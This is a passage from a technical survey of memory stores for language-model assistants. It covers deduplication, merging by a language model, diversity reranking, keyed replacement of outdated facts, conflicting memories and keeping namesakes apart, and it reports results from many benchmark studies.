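|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.714 |
| Exact match | Text without differences in case and spacing | 0.6% | 0.715 |
| MinHash | Short runs of characters | 0.9% | 0.715 |
| Cosine above 0.8 | Embeddings | 8.4% | 0.712 |
| Entity match | Sets of names | 6.4% | 0.706 |
| Cross-encoder | Both texts together | 9.8% | 0.700 |

None of the filters improved recall by more than 0.001, and the three that removed the most text lowered it slightly. The collection contained few exact copies, so the test mainly shows how much harm a filter does when there is little to remove. Entity matching can also mistake different facts for duplicates, because "Marta moved to Porto" and "Marta dislikes Porto" contain the same names. It may still suit some documents, since Berdyugina and colleagues used an entity-based filter to shrink their indexes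 by 25% to 36% with retrieval quality close to the original.

### Merging with a language model

A language model can recognise that two entries give different meeting times. To avoid running the model on every pair of entries, systems usually use embeddings to find candidate pairs and have the model compare only those.

In *MemMA* (2026), a model receives a new fact along with the most similar existing entries and can skip the fact, merge it into an entry, or insert it separately. *MemRefine* (2026) applies a similar method to a store that already exists. It takes the two most similar entries, and a model deletes one, merges them, or keeps both. The process repeats until the store is small enough.

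MemMA's prompt forbids merging entries with different dates or about different occurrences of an activity. If the user went running on Tuesday and again on Thursday, merging the two entries would make it impossible to count the runs. The system in *MemCode* (2026) leaves groups of entries unmerged when the count matters. *Thinking Ahead* (2026) uses a simpler rule and merges similar facts only if their dates fall within seven days. That rule would allow the Tuesday and Thursday runs to be merged, and it would keep the Lisbon entries from March, April and June separate.

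The choice of which version to keep also matters. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) describes how a system can lose numbers when a model labels a new entry a duplicate and the system keeps the older, often vaguer one. For example, it could keep "Marta pays rent" and discard "Marta pays €900 in rent." When that system removed duplicates in bulk, it kept the entry with the smallest identifier, an arbitrary choice. SLICE-Mem also keeps the earlier copy but marks the later one as redundant. MemCode archives old facts with pointers to their replacements. Both approaches make a wrong merge easier to undo than deletion does.

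Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026), in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*, compared removing near-duplicates with a more drastic method, which replaces clusters of similar messages with summaries. On 500 LongMemEval questions with about 50 sessions each, searching the raw conversations gave 78.4% accuracy. Removing near-duplicates gave 76.8%, a difference within the margin of error. Summarizing clusters gave 48.4%, and accuracy on questions about what the assistant had said fell from 94.6% to 39.3%. Their software did the clustering without a language model, so careful merging by a model might lose less.

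LongMemEval contains little repetition, so Kerestecioglu and colleagues also used 120,000 events from the issue tracker of the code editor VSCode. Their system reduced the store by 58% and raised retention precision, the share of retained events that later activity referred to, from 75.4% to 97.2%. They credit deduplication with most of the gain.

Precision does not measure how many useful events the system removed. The system kept 42% of the events. If precision has its usual meaning here, 97.2% of those were useful, so the useful events that remained made up 41% of the original store (0.42 × 0.972), compared with 75.4% before removal. The system would then have dropped almost half of the useful events, though copies of some of them may have survived. The test included no questions, so it can't show whether an agent would have needed the dropped events.

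There are few other tests of merging. *HEAMS* (Goel, Lavoie and colleagues, 2026), a collection of ten benchmarks for agent memory, lists useful consolidation among the things a memory system should do, but none of its benchmarks covers it.

### Choosing varied results

A system can also leave the repeats in the store and avoid returning them together. Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, proposed a method for this called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). It picks results one at a time, each time choosing the entry d with the highest value of

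λ × sim(d, q) − (1 − λ) × max sim(d, s),

where q is the question, s ranges over the entries already chosen, and λ is a number from 0 to 1. The first term rewards a match with the question, and the second penalises similarity to the closest entry already chosen. With λ = 1, the method is ordinary top-k retrieval.

In Marta's case, the method first picks "Marta lives in Lisbon", the best match. The table shows the next step with λ = 0.7 and invented similarities between entries.

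| Entry | Cosine with question | Cosine with first pick | MMR score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marta is living in Lisbon | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.290 |
| Marta lives in Lisbon, Portugal | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.286 |
| Marta Alves, the accountant, lives in Braga | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.309 |
| Marta moved to Porto in May | 0.79 | 0.78 | **0.319** |
| Marta likes hiking | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.255 |

Porto's score is 0.7 × 0.79 − 0.3 × 0.78 = 0.319, so it takes second place, even though the four entries about Lisbon and Braga match the question better. With λ = 0.5, the hiking entry would come second instead, because it differs most from the first pick.

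The penalty applies to any entry that resembles an earlier pick, so it also lowers the score of a correction worded like that pick. Suppose the new entry read "Marta lives in Porto" and had a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the question and 0.95 with the first pick. It would score 0.296, below the Braga entry and barely above the second Lisbon entry.

Sun (2026) tried a stricter rule in *MemX*, a memory system for assistants that run on the user's own computer. The rule returns at most one entry for each combination of type and tags. In a store of entries generated from templates, variants of one topic had filled all five results for some queries. The rule raised the share of queries with a correct entry in the top three from 94.6% to 97.3%, which is only one more query out of 37.

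On 220,349 untagged facts from LongMemEval, Sun's full system found a right entry in the top five for 51.6% of questions, compared with 56.6% for plain embedding search. Sun attributes the lower score to the rule, because facts without tags all count as the same combination, so only one could be returned. That can't be the whole explanation, because the full system ranked a right entry first for only 29.8% of questions, so it must have returned more than one entry for many others. The two systems also differed in other ways, such as keyword search.

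### When repeats help

Repeats of a competing entry take up search results that could have included the target, but repeats of the target can help the search find it. Suppose three differently worded entries state that Marta lives in Porto, and each has a 0.6 chance of being retrieved for a given question. If those chances were independent, the probability of retrieving at least one would be 1 − 0.4³ = 0.94. In practice, similar entries tend to fail together, so the gain is smaller. Different wordings can still help, because "Marta lives in Porto now" would match "Where does Marta live?" better than "Marta moved to Porto in May" does.

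Cho and Lee (2026), in *RARE*, tried to separate the effects of repetition and similarity. They split documents into single facts and used embeddings and a language model to find facts that recurred in other passages. They then wrote questions that each required one to four facts, and accepted any passage that contained a required fact. The last column shows how often the top ten results from Qwen3-8B, one of the strongest embedding models they tested, contained every fact a question required.

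| Documents | Facts repeated in another passage | Average cosine between passages | All required facts found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company reports | 63.2% | 0.351 | 47.4% |
| Patents | 49.7% | 0.290 | 63.1% |
| US laws | 25.1% | 0.407 | 41.5% |
| Wikipedia | 1.4% | 0.088 | 88.7% |

Success fell steadily as similarity rose, but it did not rise or fall consistently with repetition. Company reports had the most repeated facts, yet the search did better on them than on laws. Cho and Lee suggest that similarity causes confusion, while repetition gives the search more places to find the evidence. Four collections are too few to establish this, particularly as they differ in subject and style. The scoring also favours repetition, because a repeated fact has more passages that count as correct.

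Repetition causes more trouble when a question needs several facts. In the company reports, the search found the necessary information for 90.1% of one-fact questions but only 8.5% of four-fact questions. On Wikipedia, it still succeeded on 66.4% of four-fact questions. Cho and Lee attribute the drop in the company reports to passages that repeat one fact and displace passages containing the others.

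Repeats could also help the answering model by confirming a fact. Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, using 1,900 questions about invented events, which the models could not have learned about in training. Every document in the prompt supported the right answer. The models received copies of one document, paraphrases of it, or separately written documents in different genres, such as a news story and a blog post.

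| Model | One document | Five copies | Five paraphrases | Five separate documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 53.2% | 52.5% | 56.7% | 77.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.6% | 66.3% | 67.3% | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.6% | 72.1% | 71.6% | 87.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 68.9% | 68.2% | 67.7% | 80.1% |

Copies and paraphrases made little difference to accuracy, while separately written documents raised it by 11 to 24 percentage points. The gain held on 252 questions where no document contained the answer's exact wording or a close match.

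Ross and colleagues conclude that models benefit from variety itself, but some genres were also easier to answer from. The 8B Llama model was right 84.6% of the time when given only an encyclopedia article and 61.9% when given only a social media post. Every set of five documents included an encyclopedia article, so much of the gain may come from that one document. The experiment also had no competing entries, so it didn't test what happens when copies displace the target, as the repeated history did in Ding and colleagues' tests.

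This is a reason for a memory store to keep separate accounts of a fact but not extra copies of one account. If the user mentions Porto on three different days, that is better evidence than one mention, but three entries extracted from the same message add no evidence. Mem0 keeps every extracted fact as a separate record because overwriting would lose the history of changes. A merged entry can preserve much of that history if it lists the date and source of each mention. The store can also index several wordings of the fact that all point to the merged entry. Each wording gives the search another chance to find the entry, which still appears only once in the results.

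## Keeping the current value of a fact ahead of its old values

Even after merging the three Lisbon entries into one, a system has no basis for ranking Porto above Lisbon without information that Porto has replaced it.

### Why an old value matches so well

An old value and its replacement are relevant to the same question, so a good search should find both. The old one often matches the question better because people tend to state a lasting fact in the words that a later question will use ("Marta lives in Lisbon") and to report a change as an event ("Marta moved to Porto in May"). People have also had more time to repeat the old fact.

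Similarity also doesn't reliably reveal that a fact has changed when the system saves the new entry, as with the meeting that moved from 9:30 to 10:45. *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) tested this on 98 labelled pairs of statements. Statements that contradicted the original had an average cosine similarity to it of 0.812, and statements that repeated it averaged 0.800. With only 22 contradictions and 32 repeats, the gap of 0.012 doesn't establish that contradictions are usually closer, but it does show how much the two groups overlap. At a threshold of 0.98, the best that Yadav found, a third of the pairs above the threshold were not repeats, and more than two thirds of the repeats fell below it.

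### Four ways to handle a change

The simplest remedy is to overwrite the old entry. This removes a competitor from the search, but the system can no longer look up where Marta lived last year. *PACMI* (2026), a proposal for managing outdated memories, notes that an entry may be useless for current decisions and still be valid as history. Overwriting also loses the correct value if the system misread the message that prompted the update.

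Another option is to keep both entries with their dates and rank recent ones higher. When Deng and Sinchaisri added a recency bonus to BM25, the share of prompts with an outdated value fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. A larger bonus would also push down old facts that are still true, such as Marta's birthday.

A developer can also let the answering model decide which value is current. In one of Deng and Sinchaisri's tests, every entry in the prompt had a date. Telling a 7-billion-parameter model to use the most recent one raised its share of correct answers from 62.9% to 65.4%. Removing outdated entries before the search raised it to 84.2%.

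Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the effect of having an old value in the prompt. They numbered the statements and told the model that a higher-numbered statement replaces a lower-numbered one. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B answered all 74 questions correctly when the prompt held the newest statement and three unrelated ones. When a statement with the old value replaced one of the unrelated ones, Qwen2.5 got 44.6% right and Qwen3 87.8%, and every wrong answer gave the old value.

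When Poikarayil and colleagues raised the limit on retrieved text from 64 to 512 tokens (word fragments), Qwen2.5's accuracy on 100 questions fell from 45% to 32%, even though the retrieved text always included the newest statement. The test probably overstates the risk for personal facts, because many of its updates replaced a true value with a false one, such as changing the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* from Pierre Beaumarchais to Thomas Kyd. The models' training therefore favoured the old answer.

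The fourth option is to retire the old value, keeping it as history but leaving it out of ordinary searches. This avoids both losing the old value, as overwriting does, and putting conflicting values in the prompt, if the system can tell which entry to retire.

### Replacement by key, step by step

Keyed replacement uses a key, made up of an entity and a slot, to find the entry to retire. Suppose the user writes on 2 June that their sister Marta moved to Porto in May.

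1. The system extracts the entity (the user's sister Marta), the slot (home city) and the value (Porto).
2. It looks for an active entry with the same entity and slot.
3. If there is none, it saves the new entry. If there is one with the same value, it records another mention. If the value differs, it closes the old entry and opens the new one in a single operation, so that no search can find both or neither.
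4. Later searches rank only the active entries.

Similarity plays no part in the third step. The store might then hold these records:

| Entity | Slot | Value | Active from | Active until |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sister Marta | Home city | Lisbon | 3 March | 2 June |
| Sister Marta | Home city | Porto | 2 June | – |
| Marta Alves | Home city | Braga | 12 April | – |

The method guarantees at most one active value per key, as long as the system applies updates one at a time. Each update closes the key's active value, if there is one, and opens a new one, leaving exactly one. By induction, the guarantee holds after any number of updates. Deng and Sinchaisri, who give this proof, stress that it concerns the state of the store and not whether the value is true.

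The dates in the table record when the store learned each fact, which database designers call transaction time. Marta moved in May, though, so answering where she lived on 25 May requires a second pair of dates for when each fact was true, called valid time. A store that keeps both kinds of dates is called bitemporal.

Retiring Lisbon leaves three active entries in the example: Braga with a cosine of 0.81, Porto with 0.79 and hiking with 0.60. Porto has risen from fifth place to second, so a search with k = 3 now returns it. A search with k = 1 would still return Braga, because Marta Alves's address is current and has its own key.

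### Results with correct keys

Deng and Sinchaisri tested the method on five simulated message archives. Each contained 1,000 unrelated messages and 160 slots, such as the time of a meeting or the deadline of a project, whose values changed up to four times. The assistant had to complete an unfinished message, such as "the standup with Alex is at", using up to six retrieved facts. Two stores received identical facts, but only one used the keys. None of the 1,200 prompts contained an outdated value when the store used keys, compared with the 70.3% noted earlier when it ignored them.

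A prompt counts as clean if it contains the current value and neither an old value nor a value belonging to someone else with the same name. Without keys, 79.4% of prompts were clean when the slot had never changed, 23.3% after one change and 4.7% after two. With keys, between 87% and 90% were clean however often the slot had changed, and nearly all the remaining errors involved people who shared a first name.

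The simulated slots changed more often than most personal facts do, so Deng and Sinchaisri recalculated the results for a store in which 70% of facts never change. With keys, 87.7% of prompts were still clean. Without keys, the share of clean prompts rose from 24.7% to 60.3%. The ranking method mattered much less. Among active facts, 87.3% of prompts were clean using BM25 with the conversation participants' names, and 83.6% were clean using dense retrieval.

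Yadav, who develops the commercial memory system MemStrata, reports similar results for it on software facts that change, such as function names and version numbers. Across four small tests, MemStrata answered 95% to 100% of questions correctly, while plain embedding search answered 20% to 43% correctly. That comparison overstates MemStrata's advantage, because the answering model often declined to answer when it used plain search. When the model had to answer, plain search was correct 63% to 85% of the time and gave the old value 15% to 40% of the time, compared with at most 3% for MemStrata.

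Labeling old values as outdated may partly help stores that must keep them searchable. In an earlier version of Yadav's tests, the old entries accidentally carried the label "[OUTDATED]", and removing it lowered the accuracy of a search with a language-model re-ranker by 14 points.

### When the key is wrong

Keys can fail in two ways. In a missed merge, two values of one slot get different keys, such as "home city" for Lisbon and "residence" for Porto, so both stay active. In a false merge, a fact gets the key of another slot. If the system files "Marta's office is in Gaia" under her home city, it wrongly replaces Porto with Gaia as the current value.

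Deng and Sinchaisri introduced each kind of error at random into the keyed store.

| Error rate | Missed merges: prompts with an old value | False merges: questions whose current value is no longer active |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10.0% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 19.3% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 37.0% | 22.5% |

At a rate of 20%, both errors reduced the share of clean prompts by about the same amount, to 57.9% and 55.3%. But the answering model may still pick the current value after a missed merge, because that value is usually in the prompt beside the old one. No search of active entries can find the current value after a false merge.

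This difference helps explain why language models did worse than a simple rule at assigning keys. The rule assigned a key only if a sentence contained a known name, a word for a slot and a value of the right type. Deng and Sinchaisri had a model rephrase the messages, which made the rule miss many of them. They then compared the rule with four small models from 2024 on 1,268 messages and 720 questions.

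| Key assigner | Messages without a key | Messages in the wrong slot | Questions whose current value was lost | Clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 245 | 0 | 4.7% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7 | 88 | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2 7B | 11 | 93 | 34.2% | 56.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 | 13 | 27.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 25 | 38 | 30.7% | 59.3% |

The models found nearly every key, but they sometimes filed a meeting's room under the key for its time, so a new room replaced the time as the current value. The rule left such doubtful cases alone, and its misses did less harm because they deleted nothing.

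Misfiled messages can't explain all the lost values, however. Qwen2.5 7B put only 13 messages in the wrong slot, yet the current value was lost for 198 questions. A misfiled message can affect two slots, the one it belongs to and the one it lands in, and the test asks at most two questions about each. The 13 messages can therefore account for at most 52 of the 198 questions. The models may also have misread values, or given keys to messages that weren't about any of the slots.

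Even an accurate key can be too broad or too narrow. In another test, each person had two regular meetings, a standup and a sync. A single "meeting" key merged them, so the prompt contained the current value for only half the questions. Separate keys for the two meetings fixed this, but keys that are too narrow stop the system from recognising updates.

Messages can also arrive late. If the user imports old emails in July and one of them says that Marta lives in Lisbon, a system that orders updates by arrival will replace Porto, her current city, with Lisbon. When Deng and Sinchaisri delivered the messages for 30% of the slots out of order, the share of clean prompts fell from 87.7% to 74.7%. Ordering updates by the date of the message restored the original result, but the system has to know that date and trust it.

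### Keys without a fixed list of slots

The simulated archives had only six types of slot, and the rule had a list of them all. Real conversations come with no such list, so a model has to invent a key for each slot and reuse it months later. Deng and Sinchaisri tested this on LongMemEval with 32 questions about facts that had changed. Qwen2 7B assigned 1,025 different keys to 1,198 messages. The old and new values did not get the same key for any of the 32 questions.

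Showing the model existing keys that resembled the new message helped in only two of the 32 cases, and no other method did better. It also raised the share of keys that joined facts from unrelated questions from 4.2% to 29.4%. Because there were so few merges, 59% to 72% of prompts still contained an old value. These results show that the perfect score on the simulated archives depended on having the right keys. Consistent keys may still be achievable, since the sample was small and the models were modest.

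Yadav had the same problem with MemStrata, which recognised about 97% of changes when each sentence followed a template with one changing value, but about 44% in messier text. Yadav judged the messier test flawed and excluded it from the reported accuracies.

A developer can narrow the problem by using keys only for a short list of slots that matter to the application, such as addresses, employers and appointments. Evidence from the simulated archives also suggests that it is better to leave an uncertain fact without a key than to guess one.

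### Changes that nobody announces

Sometimes no message states the new value. The user might say that Marta is setting up the electricity in her new flat in Porto, without mentioning that she has left Lisbon. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 cases of this kind, each a pair of messages hidden in a long chat history. In half, the later message concerns the same slot as the earlier one. In the other half, a change in one slot makes the value of another out of date, as when a user breaks a leg and can't cycle to work for now.

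Each case was tested with three prompts: a direct question about whether the old fact still held, a request that wrongly assumed it did, and a practical request that mentioned neither message. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 55.2% overall with the whole history in its prompt. For changes within one slot, it answered 92% of the direct questions correctly but only 30% of the requests with a false assumption. For knock-on changes, it scored 69% and 14%.

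Chao and colleagues also examined LightMem, a retrieval-based memory system. For direct questions, it ranked old evidence first in 88.2% of cases and new evidence first in 5.2%. Those questions named the old fact ("does the user still commute by cycling?"), which explains much of the imbalance. For practical requests, the figures were 25.5% and 20.2%.

When LightMem saved the new message, its search for related entries found the old one in 60.5% of cases, but it classified only 3.3% of these old entries as needing an update. Finding the old entry was therefore easier than detecting that it was out of date.

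Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, makes that judgement a separate step. After each session, a language model reviews entries in the slots that the new information might affect. It keeps, retires or replaces each one, or marks its current value as unknown. The last option is useful when, for example, the model learns that Marta has left Lisbon but not where she went. With GPT-4o-mini, CUPMem scored 68.0%, compared with 8.7% for the same model reading the history directly. It scored much lower on practical requests, at 32% for changes within one slot and 43% for knock-on changes.

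*PACMI* also addresses knock-on changes, and proposes recording which memories depend on which. When Marta's city changes, the system could then recheck the restaurant tips the user saved for visiting her.

### Questions about earlier values

Old values matter when someone asks about the past. *MINTEVAL* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested seven systems on 15,600 questions about information that keeps changing. The material consists of short stories about people and objects, simulated dialogues, Wikipedia revisions and code changes. A history contains 86 updates on average, and the longest is 1.8 million tokens. Some questions ask for the current value and others for an earlier one, while the rest require putting events in order, counting them or combining several facts.

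The systems averaged 27.9%, and the best, MemAgent, reached 33.4%. They scored 47.5% on questions about current values but only 21.0% on those about earlier values. Interference may not be the only reason for the gap, because a question about "the version two edits prior" also requires the system to count edits. Lee and colleagues also found that explicit dates in the text and the question reduced the losses considerably.

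Some systems discarded information they needed. SimpleMem, which compresses what it stores, often lost the link between a fact and the revision it came from, so it did poorly on questions about a particular revision. AtomMem and Mem-α had the opposite problem. They can edit and delete entries, but 87.6% and 65.9% of their operations, respectively, added new ones, even though many revisions made small changes to existing facts.

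Lee and colleagues checked whether four of the systems had the evidence needed for the Wikipedia questions in their memory or search results. The evidence was missing in 41.7% of cases. In another 25.2%, the evidence was there but the answering model still got the question wrong. Lee and colleagues conclude that retrieval and memory building are the main bottleneck, but the answering model failed in 43% of the cases where it had the evidence (25.2 of 58.3), which is close to the 41.7% rate of missing evidence.

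Both rates come from small models. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B wrote the answers in most tests, and the models that managed the memories in MemAgent, AtomMem and Mem-α had 4 to 14 billion parameters. Stronger models would probably recognise more of the updates and use the evidence better.

### When the newest statement should not win

Keyed replacement assumes that a new value is a true update. In *MemConflict*, Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared such updates with two other kinds of conflict. In one, a later statement wrongly contradicts something that can't change, such as the user's birthplace. In the other, both values are right under different conditions, such as coffee in the morning and milk in the evening. They simulated 12 users with about 52 sessions each and tested six memory systems.

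| System | True updates | False contradictions | Conditional values |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangMem | 49.7% | 19.4% | 15.6% |
| Memobase | 40.6% | 41.7% | 24.3% |
| Letta | 39.6% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| MemOS | 37.9% | 43.8% | 84.5% |
| A-Mem | 36.0% | 26.4% | 71.2% |
| Mem0 | 12.2% | 19.4% | 76.7% |

LangMem was the most accurate system on true updates and among the least accurate on the other conflicts, as expected of a system that lets new information replace old. Even on updates, it answered correctly in only 49.7% of cases, although it retrieved the right memory in 78.4%. In most other combinations of system and conflict, the larger share of errors came from failing to retrieve the right memory.

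A system could reduce the damage from false contradictions by marking some slots, such as birthplace, as fixed. If a second birthplace appeared, the system would ask the user about it instead of replacing the first. Automatically keeping the first value is the right answer throughout this part of *MemConflict*, but it would be wrong whenever the user is correcting an earlier mistake.

A fact whose value depends on circumstances needs a more detailed key. If Marta spends weekdays in Porto and weekends in Lisbon, a single slot for her home city will keep replacing one true value with the other. The store could record a weekday home and a weekend home, but a question that doesn't mention the day still has no single answer.

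*When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 541 cases in which the memories don't settle the question. Some preferences depend on context the user doesn't mention, some habits keep starting and stopping, and some sources disagree, as when a written insurance policy conflicts with a verbally promised exception. Two language models graded the answers on a 20-point scale for noticing and explaining the conflict, showing suitable caution, asking a useful question and staying faithful to the memories.

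All five models tested averaged below 15 points, even when the prompt contained all the relevant memories. They were better at describing a conflict than at asking the question that would resolve it. Habits that come and go were the hardest, averaging 10 to 11 points, because the latest entry is weak evidence of whether the habit will last.

Fixed rules for choosing between stored entries don't work well. Preferring the newest entry always commits the agent to one phase of a changing habit, and a majority vote ended in a tie in 28% of the cases that depended on context. Yang and colleagues instead had the model first choose an action, such as answering conditionally, asking the user, checking a source or suggesting a reversible trial, and then write the reply. This led all three models they tried to reply with a more appropriate degree of caution.

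The model can choose well between conflicting memories only if the store has kept both. When Yang and colleagues had four memory systems build stores from conversations, Letta preserved the full conflict in 91.7% of cases, Mem0 in 69.1%, A-Mem in 47.0% and MemOS in 46.2%.

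## Keeping facts about similar people and things apart

After the Lisbon entry is retired, the entry about Marta Alves, the accountant, is still the best match for "Where does Marta live?" To rule it out, the system has to work out which person the question and each entry are about. This is entity resolution, the task of deciding which names and records refer to the same real person, company or thing.

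### How two people become confused

The simplest cause of interference is a shared first name. If a user calls two women "Marta", a question about one matches the stored address of the other. Company names can overlap in the same way.

Embeddings capture what a text is about better than which person or company it belongs to. Amin (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, indexed 508,714 passages about business risks from the annual reports of 5,210 US companies. On questions about a single company's report, embedding search succeeded in 3 of 15 attempts. A system that first looked up the company's official identifier, then fetched the text filed under it, succeeded in all 15. The test was small, with five questions asked three times each. Another system Amin tried, which turns questions into database queries, gave six confidently false answers, all because it treated different people with the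 same surname as one person.

The system can also write an entry without naming its subject. For example, "She moved to Porto in May" doesn't identify Marta and shares no words with "Where does Marta live?" Replacing pronouns with names helps only if the system picks the right name. *Semantic Anchoring in Agentic Memory* (2025) describes a system that merged a long chain of pronouns into one group, then returned a guest's preferences when the question was about an agent.

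The worst case is a record that combines two people. Suppose the system files both women under "Marta" and uses keyed replacement. On 12 April it replaces Lisbon with Braga as the current home, and on 2 June it replaces Braga with Porto. The store now lists Porto as the home of both women, and the accountant's real address appears only as a former home of "Marta".

Loose name matching makes such merges more likely, but strict matching misses many real links. In *Compaction, decay and reinforcement in a two-tier conversational memory* (2026), a language model wrote 11,902 links between facts and entities, and 38.8% of them named an entity that was not in the store. Most were near misses on compound names, so the system accepts a match when the names overlap by at least 0.5. If overlap means shared words divided by distinct words, "Marta" and "Marta Alves" score 0.5 and would match.

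### Earlier tests of shared names

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati and colleagues, 2021) introduced AmbER, a test built from Wikipedia entities that share a name, such as Abe Lincoln the president and Abe Lincoln the jazz trombonist. Each question, such as "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?", contained enough information to identify the right entity.

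The study compared a keyword search (TF-IDF, a relative of BM25), the embedding search DPR, and two programs, BLINK and Bootleg, that try to match names to Wikipedia entities. The table gives results for questions about people. The best-known person with each name is the one whose article had the most page views.

| Search | Right article first: best-known person | Right article first: others | Namesake ranked above right article: best-known person | Namesake ranked above right article: others |
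|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 28.2% | 7.3% | 27.9% | 76.1% |
| DPR | 19.6% | 7.9% | 2.6% | 27.0% |
| BLINK | 40.5% | 24.6% | 4.4% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg | 77.1% | 59.1% | 3.7% | 28.7% |

Every program did worse on the less famous person. Confusion between namesakes doesn't explain all the errors. DPR failed to rank the right article first for 92% of questions about lesser-known people, but a namesake's article ranked above the right one for only 27%. Seven volunteers choosing among three articles about people with the same name picked the right one every time, while the programs did so 43% to 80% of the time.

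A memory store can have a similar imbalance between a user's private contacts, even though fame on Wikipedia matters little for them. If the user knows two people named Marta, and talks about one every day but has mentioned the other only once, a search for the second Marta has many more chances to return an entry about the first.

Later tests measured how well models use the documents a search returns. *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave language models documents about several namesakes and a question that applied to all of them. A complete answer had to name each person with the right fact. GPT-4 did this for 58% of questions when given examples, 20 points more than without them, and models sometimes merged facts about different people. More recent results are better where the records contain other clues. In one *HELEA* (2026) test, every difficult wrong match had exactly the same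 name as the right one, so a program could separate them only by their relations to other entities. Adding a language model to re-rank the matches raised the F1 score, which balances false matches against missed ones, from 0.719 to 0.931.

### The wrong person in a lower place

Even when the right fact ranks first, a lower-ranked fact about someone with the same name can also reach the prompt. Deng and Sinchaisri found 94 such cases. Their keyed stores produced 145 wrong-person errors in total, all among the 223 of 1,200 questions that used an ambiguous first name.

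Retiring old values with keys raised the share of prompts containing a wrong person's fact from 0.4% to 12.1%. The right person's old values had probably been filling places in the prompt, and retiring them let a namesake's current value take those places.

Deng and Sinchaisri tried three ways to remove facts about the namesake. A score cutoff drops any fact that scores below 70% of the top score. A participant filter keeps only facts about the person the user is writing to. An entity score estimates which of the namesakes the user means. In the last column, the namesakes' facts had the same wording and arrived on the same day.

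| Rule | Prompts with a wrong person's fact | Clean prompts | Facts about third parties found | Clean prompts when facts are nearly identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.1% | 87.7% | 98.5% | 0% |
| Score cutoff | 0.8% | 98.3% | 97.5% | 90.8% |
| Participant filter | 0% | 99.8% | 2.0% | 100% |
| Entity score | 3.2% | 96.7% | 98.5% | 100% |

The participant filter works almost perfectly unless the user asks about someone who isn't a participant. If the user wanted help writing to their mother about Marta, the filter would exclude almost everything the assistant knows about Marta. The simple cutoff beat the entity score on the main test, partly because the recipient of the message was usually the person the fact was about, which raised the right fact's score. The cutoff did less well with nearly identical facts.

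### Scoring two Martas

For a message to one person, the entity score of a candidate e is

score(e) = r + a + 0.25 × 2^(−t/30).

Here r is 1 if e is the recipient and 0 otherwise. The association a is the share of the recipient's links in the memory graph that lead to e, weighted by strength, and t is the number of days since the store last recorded a current fact about e. The system turns the scores into probabilities by computing exp(score/0.5) for each candidate and dividing it by the sum of that value over all candidates.

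Suppose the user is writing to their mother and mentions "Marta". The figures for association and time are invented.

| | Sister Marta | Marta Alves |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | 0 | 0 |
| Association with the mother | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Recency | 0.125 (30 days ago) | 0.25 (today) |
| Score | 0.525 | 0.300 |
| e^(score/0.5) | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| Probability | 0.61 | 0.39 |

The system selects the sister, even though the accountant was mentioned more recently. It then keeps facts about the sister and facts that concern neither woman, and discards facts about the accountant, including the one that mentions Braga.

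If the user were writing to Marta Alves instead, and she had no link to the sister, the accountant's probability would be 0.90. It would be the same even if the user wrote "my sister Marta", because the formula has no term for the other words in the message. A language model can use those words, but when Deng and Sinchaisri tried one in place of the formula, it did slightly worse on the same questions, with 93.1% clean prompts against 96.9%. Those questions gave only a first name, so the model had little else to use.

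The result also depends on how the store records names. When one name contains all the words of another, the system treats them as names for the same entity. This correctly joins "Halcyon" and "the Halcyon", which are the same project. It would also wrongly join "Marta", the sister, with "Marta Alves", so the sister needs a fuller name in the store, such as "Sister Marta".

### Two speakers called John

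Even a good score can't separate people stored under the same name. Deng and Sinchaisri put all ten LoCoMo conversations, three of which have a speaker called John, into one store. For questions about speakers who share a first name, 54.3% of prompts contained a fact from the conversation of another speaker with the same first name. Filtering by conversation partner lowered this to 30.1%.

The entity score could not help because it is used to choose between stored entities, and the store had reduced every John to the same string, "john". A filter for "john" also lets through facts about any John, which probably explains much of the remaining 30.1%.

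These figures count every fact from the wrong conversation, including facts that wouldn't affect the answer, and few real users would pool the conversations of strangers. Deng and Sinchaisri counted the errors using a record of which conversation each fact came from. A store that included the source conversation in each person's identity could have kept the Johns separate, but it would then need other evidence to recognise the same John in two conversations.

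Misattribution can do more damage when an agent acts on what it retrieves. In tests reported in *Whose Credential Is It?* (2026), agents sometimes used one person's saved login for another person's task. Filtering the records by owner largely prevented these mix-ups.

### Linking similar names without merging them

Ahuja, Tanov and colleagues (2026), in *DISCERN*, describe a memory system from Amazon that postpones the choice between similar entities until someone asks a question. When it finds two similar names, it calculates

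0.6 × name overlap + 0.4 × cosine similarity.

The system combines name overlap and cosine similarity into one score. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system links the two records as similar but never merges them. For example, two invented companies, Zephyron Cloud Solutions and Zephyron Cloud Systems, have revenues of $5.1 billion and $18 million, respectively. Their names share two of four distinct words, an overlap of 0.5. With a cosine similarity of 0.9, their combined score would be 0.66. The link makes the system compare the companies before it answers, while each record keeps its own revenue.

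When a question arrives, a language model searches the store in several steps and narrows down the candidates. What the system does next depends on what is left:

- If two or more candidates remain, it asks the user which one they mean.
- If none remains, or the only one has no current value for the property in question, it declines to answer.
- If one remains and its value has changed, it gives the current value and notes the earlier one.
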